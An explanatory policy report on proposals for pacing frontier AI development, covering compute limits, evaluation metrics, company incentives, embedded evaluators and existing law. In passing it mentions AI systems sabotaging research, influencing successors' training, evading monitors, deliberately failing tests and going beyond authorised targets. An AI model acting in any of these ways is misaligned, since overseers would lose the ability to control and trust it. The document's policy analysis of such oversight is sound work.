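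The promise not to train on customers' data would hold back reliability in particular if Narayanan is right that agents learn to handle unusual cases by doing real jobs. Engineers could still read about a botched refund and write a similar test, but the agent couldn't learn directly from the job it got wrong. A pause would go further, since nobody could retrain a model while every chip was serving customers. Engineers could still improve the tools and checks around the model, so its reliability in use might keep rising.

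The 25 percent for safety research is harder to enforce. Most research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its own projects than an inspector does. The group would have inspectors check only that the company has published the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest models. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent and allow exceptions for code that reveals how a model is built.

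A fixed share also allows more capability research as companies buy more chips. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed spends half its compute on capability research. The AI Futures Project's example leaves 5 percent for it, and the group assumes that safety research would help capability as much as another 5 percent would, so the effective cut is fivefold, from 50 percent to 10. If total compute doubles every six months, the lab regains its original amount of research compute after about 14 months, though it still has a fifth of what it would have had without the rule. The group says that most of the extra time from a fixed share comes at lower levels of capability, when it is worth less, and wants the government to adjust the shares as models improve.

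felipecalerof would put a hard cap on each company's research compute for the year, instead of setting shares, and a rising tax on use below the cap. A cap suits dangers that arrive suddenly, such as a loss of control, while a tax suits harms that grow gradually. The tax also lets the most valuable research continue, but it slows companies less as AI becomes more profitable, because they become willing to pay more. A company could split itself in two to get two caps, so inspectors would have to add up the compute of related firms. They would also have to decide how to count compute used by a model that writes training data or does the company's accounts.

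As a backstop, felipecalerof would cap the size of single training runs, which are harder to disguise. But by one estimate the final training run uses only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, and developers can now build frontier models with surprisingly little compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A cap of 10²⁷ operations, felipecalerof's illustrative figure, would not have affected those models.

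Any limit on research compute could also discourage careful testing. Measuring consistency and robustness means running the same tasks many times, and a company with limited compute might cut those repeats first unless the rule exempted testing.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

Of the measures in the main proposals, the nine-month lag comes closest to deliberately slowing gains in reliability. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, a model nine months behind the frontier can handle tasks only about a sixth as long, and under the half-life model it fails almost six times as often per hour of human work. Companies would have to use these less reliable agents for their AI research, while customers could use the newest ones immediately.

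The AI Futures Project sees that reversal as an advantage, because the public would get access to each new model before it had helped to build its successor. The lag would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train the next model to share their aims. It would slow progress most if AI research was accelerating quickly. People who doubt that AI can greatly speed up its own development have less reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

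Amodei's version is much milder. It would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and only on significantly more capable models. At METR's rate, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in that time. The wait is part of Amodei's outline for a federal law, which also covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and the overall pace of frontier AI development.

The wait could still help people find faults. OpenAI took two months to understand what its agents had done in May 2026. A 60-day wait might just have covered that time, but Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would not have.

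Both rules require inspectors to decide what counts as AI research. A model that designs a training run is clearly doing AI research, but a model that fixes a bug in software the whole company uses is a harder case. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could learn to make these judgments with some practice. It would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

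The word "significantly" is another weakness in Amodei's rule. Suppose it meant a gain of five points on some capability index. A company could train three models in a row, each four points better than the last, and use the third immediately, even though it was 12 points better than the original. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait. It would also have to define when training ends, since a company could keep adjusting a model indefinitely.

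The Institute for Progress's plan would slow nothing until automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. The plan would probably make ordinary products more reliable, because much of the redirected effort would go into applications. It might also attract people who disagree about the danger, because those who think AI research won't accelerate much expect it never to cross the threshold.

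But the institute has not said where the threshold should be. It leaves that to careful analysis and wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines. The possible triggers felipecalerof lists include how much more productive AI makes researchers, the share of a company's compute that runs models for in-house research, and how fast scores on capability tests are rising. The companies' current figures for the first two are hard to interpret.

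Inspectors' tools are also immature. The institute recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build them. It also recommends prize competitions and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything it does. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough to check compliance with rules within the United States, and that more elaborate equipment, such as monitors on the cables between chips, matters mainly for agreements between countries.

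### Judging the risk itself

A cap on risk would limit the danger directly, whereas the other rules limit things that contribute to it. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe over a coming period and average their estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put the risk for next month at 0.2, 0.8 and 5 percent. The average is 2 percent, so a company with a limit of 1 percent would have to change its plans, even though two of the three assessors put the risk below that limit.

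Nobody could easily check afterwards whose risk estimate was right. A company whose true risk is 1 percent a month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and one whose true risk is 5 percent a month still has a 54 percent chance. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that METR's existing risk report on frontier companies contains no numerical estimates.

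Rules based on estimated risk would let companies reduce that risk in whatever way worked best. They might agree to use a safer method that needed ten times as much compute, or to withdraw a model that had tried to influence its successor's training. Assessors could also distinguish between kinds of reliability, lowering their risk estimate when an agent reliably stopped on request and raising it when the same agent became better at finishing long tasks without being noticed. Rules based on compute or on a model's age can't make that distinction.

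### A yardstick for capability

Several of these rules need a number for how capable a model is. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best scores rise by about 16.6 points a year, so that interval covers about five months of progress. If a model scored near a limit, the company could reasonably dispute whether the model had crossed it.

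Companies could also train their models to do badly on the tests. Pachocki considers ordinary benchmarks too easy to game and too open to interpretation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's scores on it, even though this lets competitors see where OpenAI stands.

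Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

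Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Using natural logarithms, it is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

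OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

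Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared the scores OpenAI published with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

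| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same score, despite being nearly three years apart. Over those years, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models grew from minutes to hours. Nearly all of that improvement in finishing tasks came from work that perplexity does not measure.

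Kaplan also objects that companies could easily worsen their scores, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to give models aims that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

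*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could worsen a model's score. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. A subtler method would be to train a model that averages 0.70 on 99 of every 100 tokens but gives the remaining one a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. Its overall score would be 1.15, making it look weaker than GPT-3.5. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. But companies also have legitimate reasons to change how they divide text into tokens or what they train a model to predict.

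OpenAI's scores come from its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Anthropic uses its own data and units, so people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A third party could probably solve this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

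A limit on perplexity might cut the speed of AI progress roughly in half if companies obeyed it honestly. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, the score on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a year of progress would take about 23 months under the limit. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 to 75 percent of normal speed. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would weaken the limit further.

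Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be better than none, provided somebody independent judges compliance, a role Pachocki's proposal assigns to no one. They would also restrict research on more efficient pretraining, so that better methods didn't accumulate while the limit was in force.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica also argues, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. These measure the danger more directly but less exactly, and embedded auditors would have to apply them to models that outsiders never see. Anthropic's own charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026.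 Inspectors who checked a limit only on released models would have missed the November one, which is considerably more capable than anything the company has released.

Perplexity is an even worse guide to reliability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose a test has two questions with two possible answers each. One model gives each right answer a probability of 0.51, so it gets both right, with a perplexity of 1.96. Another gives them 0.99 and 0.45, so it gets only one right, but its perplexity is 1.50. Perplexity also can't show whether an agent behaves the same way twice or stops when it should, because developers mostly teach those behaviors after pretraining.

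### Could a rule slow reliability alone?

The most literal approach would be to cap success rates. Suppose a law barred agents from succeeding at more than 90 percent of a standard set of tasks. A developer with a better agent could comply by making it fail at random. A customer could then run the agent three times and use a checking program to pick out a success. Random failures are independent, so all three attempts would fail on only one task in 1,000, giving the customer a success rate of 99.9 percent at three times the cost. To prevent this, the law would have to stop people from checking their agents' work.

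Customers who couldn't check would suffer the extra failures for no good reason. A developer might also make the agent fail only when it detected the official test. Enforcing a law against that would require inspectors who could tell deliberate failures from real ones, and the law would punish companies for selling products that were more reliable than allowed.

A limit on how many steps an agent may take before a person looks at its work is more practical. Inspectors could read the number from the agent's logs. The law would have to count actions rather than hours, because agents work much faster than people. But the checks would take considerable staff time. If a firm ran 1,000 jobs a day, each with 100 steps, and a person had to check the work after every tenth step except the last, there would be 9,000 checks a day. At two minutes each, they would take 300 hours, a full day's work for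 about 38 people.

People under that kind of pressure would probably approve almost anything, as many of Claude Code's users already seem to do. Firms could also pass a job from one agent to another so that no agent reached the limit. A rule would be less burdensome and harder to avoid if it counted steps across the whole job and required a person's approval only before actions that can't be undone.

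Unlike a cap, limits on high-stakes uses would give developers a strong reason to improve reliability faster, while slowing deployment. A regulator could, for instance, keep agents out of hospital prescribing until they had completed 3,000 representative cases without a serious error, enough to be 95 percent confident that the rate of such errors was below one in 1,000. Companies could try to game this rule by choosing easy cases or by describing a risky use as routine.

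Reliability research itself would be harder to slow, because the same work makes agents both more useful and safer. According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A program that catches an agent issuing a wrong refund can also catch a mistake in an AI experiment. Software that reminds an agent of its original instructions helps it finish a long task and remember what it must not do. When OpenAI stopped GPT-6 Astra from going beyond its authorised targets in tests, it made the model more reliable in a way almost everyone would want.

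A rule could exempt work on spending caps, automatic backups and honest confidence ratings, which do little to help an agent complete longer tasks. Consistency and robustness are harder cases because they also let agents work alone for longer. An inspector reading training code often couldn't tell which effect a change would have.

Inspectors could more easily see where a company uses an agent. A law could treat AI research as a high-stakes use and require a longer record of reliable behaviour there than in customer service. This would resemble the nine-month lag, but the wait would depend on evidence about the model as well as its age. A developer could keep making its agents more reliable for other uses while it collected that evidence.

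## Can competing companies slow down by themselves?

No law yet limits how fast frontier companies may improve their models, so any slowing is voluntary. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or to pace. If both pace, each earns $10 billion. If one races while the other paces, the racer earns $14 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If both race, each earns $11 billion, because customers pay more for better AI. But if either company races, there is a chance of a disaster that wipes out both. That chance is the same whether one or both race, because in this example the danger comes from the most advanced AI in existence. The table shows what a company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars.

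| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both pace | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 40 percent | 10 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

When the chance is 10 percent, a company earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each earns slightly less than if both had paced. When the chance is 40 percent, a company does better by matching its rival. If the rival races, slowing down alone would cost the company money without making anyone safer. Economists call both pacing and both racing equilibria in this case, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own choice.

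Pacing becomes an equilibrium once the chance of disaster, $q$, is above about 29 percent, because $14(1-q)$ is then less than 10. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore accept a very high risk, much of which would fall on other people.

### When a leader would stop and wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold is how capable AI can be without causing danger, given the current state of alignment research and oversight institutions. It rises steadily at a fraction $g$ of the companies' maximum development speed. When the more advanced company's AI is above the threshold, both companies face a risk of disaster, with a hazard rate that stays level or rises as the AI gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

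In the pacing strategy, a company that is behind always races. The leader races until its AI reaches the threshold or a chosen distance above it, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level at the threshold, both advance at the speed of safety research. The follower's racing does no harm, because its AI is less capable than the leader's. The leader lets its lead shrink because it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. If AI is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by pausing and the danger would continue while it waited.

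Whether companies behave this way depends on how the danger compares with the profits from speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. In the simplest case, the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold. The last two columns of the table assume $\alpha$ is 0.3 a year and $\beta$ is 0.2.

| Equilibrium | Hazard rate | If $g$ is 0.5 | If $g$ is 0.8 |
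|---|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.05 a year | Below 0.02 a year |
| Racing or pacing | Between the two limits | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Pacing only | Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 0.15 | Above 0.06 |

If both companies slow down, each makes less progress but also loses less to its rival's progress, so its profits grow more slowly by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader's profits grow more slowly by a larger amount, $(1-g)\alpha$. The danger must therefore be greater to make slowing down alone worthwhile than to make slowing down together worthwhile.

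When safety research moves faster, companies that slow down to match it give up less growth. Patient companies are also more willing to slow down if the hazard keeps rising as a race goes on. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a small advantage from racing can be enough to keep a race going. A company that is slightly ahead can race at once or slow to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down, a difference of 1.5 percent. In the same example, two companies that start level would each gain about 16 percent if both kept to the speed of safety research forever instead of racing forever, but neither can get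 that gain unless it expects the other to slow down.

That expectation is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If safety research moves at half the speed of AI development, a company that races secretly for four months gains a lead worth two months of full-speed work. Its rival can respond only after finding out. If future profits are discounted at 15 percent a year, the table's figures for $g = 0.5$ imply that companies can keep pacing at a hazard rate of 0.06 only if they discover each other's internal progress within about a year. At 0.055, they have to discover it within six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress before a company releases its models.

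The theory is a useful answer to people who think competition makes restraint impossible, but it leaves out some of the hardest problems. It assumes that both companies know how dangerous AI is and where the safety threshold lies. If they disagree, a company that puts the hazard at 0.01 will race when its rival, which puts it at 0.1, would like to pace. The theory also assumes that a disaster would ruin the companies. A disaster that harmed only the public would not restrain them unless they cared about the public or expected to pay for the damage. Companies that do care would pace more readily than the model implies.

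### What the companies have done since September

In the September essay, Amodei proposed limits that companies and governments would set together. He also proposed that Anthropic, on its own, let evaluators work inside the company. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted on some of their statements, but comparable steps by Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI are hard to find.

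Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped Artificial Analysis's ranking in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were available by the end of November. This is only weak evidence that the promises were empty, because the companies had probably begun work on most of these models before making the promises. Releases are also a poor measure of pace, because a company can keep improving models it uses only in-house. Anthropic, for example, recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

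The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives more detail on the steps Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic delayed the start of its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

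Lifland's group expects the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Those repairs could be worth more than that, although the total doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

Anthropic's other new step, the 14-day wait, is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Keeping the promise costs Anthropic fairly little money, because it can still sell a new model during the 14 days.

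OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. In November, Altman and Brockman called for limits but put no number on them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping to a limit, and rivals have nothing to match. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

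### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

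METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information. In its November report on AI research at Anthropic, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment.

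OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as limited in scope and calls its right to explain those limits publicly an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project to assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

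| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access for six people; public reports, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
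| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which give OpenAI considerable control over evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

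Evaluators have even less access to OpenAI's employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that there are no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

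Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

For pacing, what evaluators study matters as much as what they can access. OpenAI's evaluators are studying alignment and monitoring, and none has the job of telling rivals how quickly OpenAI's models are improving. METR did study the speed of research at Anthropic, but redactions in its report limit what rivals can learn. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how advanced Anthropic's models are, which METR could in principle report without revealing how Anthropic built them. The perplexity scores and loss curves that the two companies published in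 recent weeks come closer to providing that information.

### Too small, or a start?

Häggström argues that the 14-day wait would achieve little. If Anthropic trained six more generations of Claude before losing the power to stop its AI, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add only 84 days in total. He also objects strongly to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. He supports a proposal called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

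A company that stopped unilaterally would probably reduce the danger somewhat, although in the two-company example it achieves nothing because its rival keeps the danger just as high. If each company's models might escape or go wrong separately, three companies at the frontier are more dangerous than two, and one that stops removes its own share of the risk. A leader that stops also leaves its rivals without its new methods to copy. But a company that stops would lose much of its influence over those that continue, and a less careful company might take its place.

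Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as "first steps" towards the law he wants, and says the 14 days may grow. His broader defence is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pushes others to match it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices persuaded them to join. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

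Embedded evaluators are a good test of this theory. Altman promised to copy the idea within days, which supports Amodei, but OpenAI then introduced a weaker version, which suggests that a practice may lose much of its substance as it spreads. Mowshowitz argues more harshly that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate".

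Small steps could still matter by changing what rivals expect. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down if they believe others will, so one company visibly holding back might persuade the rest. To be convincing, though, it has to give something up. Postponing a training run by six weeks is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose part of its lead than a two-week wait that doesn't affect its sales.

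### Agreements between rivals

Companies are free to slow down separately, but may break competition law if they agree to do it together. US law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to limit output, even if the motive was good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the society's argument that competing on price would endanger public safety.

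Regulators have also punished rivals for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which was bad for public health, a slowdown by AI companies would be meant to protect people, but the engineers' case suggests that an American court might not accept that as a defence.

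According to ABC News, Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. A company needs neither for steps it can take alone, such as giving evaluators access, and shared safety tests would probably be fairly easy to defend under competition law. A joint limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei also hopes for, would carry much more legal risk without a government's approval.

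In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves without an explicit agreement, because each only responds to what it sees the other do. Real companies would find it hard to coordinate so exactly without talking. A public offer to wait 90 days if rivals do the same might even count as an invitation to make an illegal agreement. But companies can lawfully join in asking a government for a rule that binds them all, which is partly why their proposals depend so heavily on legislation.

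### Investors and chips

Anthropic went public in early November in a record-breaking debut. Its shares then fell below their initial price of $83, but on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, they were trading at about $99, up about 8 percent. One day's trading doesn't show what investors think of pacing, but they evidently didn't treat those steps as a disaster. A delay long enough to let a competitor take the lead would be a harder test. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, which gives them some protection if they choose caution.

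OpenAI has postponed its stock market debut until at least next year while it continues its safety work, according to ABC News. As a private company, it does not have to explain a slowdown to public shareholders every quarter, although its investors still expect a return.

Long contracts for compute add to the pressure, because a company must pay for the chips whether or not it trains new models. Suppose it owes $12 billion a year and uses half the chips for research. Leaving those chips idle for three months would waste $1.5 billion. The company could use them to serve customers or do safety research, so the contract doesn't force it to race. But managers have a strong reason to find some use for the chips, and OpenAI's researchers found one when the company restricted its Astra models in August. The easiest use may be more capability research.

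### Staff who object

Employees can pressure a company in ways that investors and rivals won't. Amodei thinks recruits can spread good practices because frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. More than 1,000 employees signed the July call for tools to slow AI development. The September endorsements from company leaders came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology.

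People who speak up can also lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

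Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. A company does need to protect secrets, some of which would help attackers or speed up rivals. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees less willing to speak up. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

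This could weaken the evaluators too. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI began requiring Apollo to involve the company before talking in any depth to employees OpenAI has not approved. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the programme's conditions unacceptable. As Von Arx points out, employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee now tells evaluators that the company is moving too fast, the company will probably hear about it.

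## Which governments could order a slowdown, and could they agree on one?

The limits that Amodei and others propose need a government that can impose them. So far, most American law on frontier AI only requires disclosure, which means a company must tell the public or an official about a danger but may then carry on. A power to halt lets an official or a court stop the company from training a model, using it in-house or releasing it. Existing law is weakest on training and in-house use, but pacing depends mostly on controlling these, because a company that holds back only its releases can keep improving its models.

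### What the law allows now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and summarize for the state the risks from models they use in-house. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use the law to stop a model.

The law does fine developers that break their own frameworks. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, ignoring it could cost the company up to $1 million. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also only 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of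 critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban from the final version. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors may find that a company is breaking its own rules, but the company doesn't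 need their approval to train or release a model.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power to halt AI models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Commission can then evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026.

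The EU's AI Act applies to models on the EU market. The European Commission can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas, and the Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Chinese officials can suspend a service that breaks the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, but those rules also don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

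| Law | Can an official stop training? | Can an official stop in-house use? | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No, but the developer must report its risk assessments | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | No, but auditors check the developer each year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | No, but the developer must give notice of large models | Mostly not | Yes, within the EU |
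| China's 2023 rules | No | No | Yes, for services offered to the public in China |

The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese company from training a model, regardless of these rules. A few smaller governments could also slow frontier AI development indirectly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could delay new data centres by blocking exports, but neither could control the chips that companies already own.

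A court might order a halt under ordinary law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

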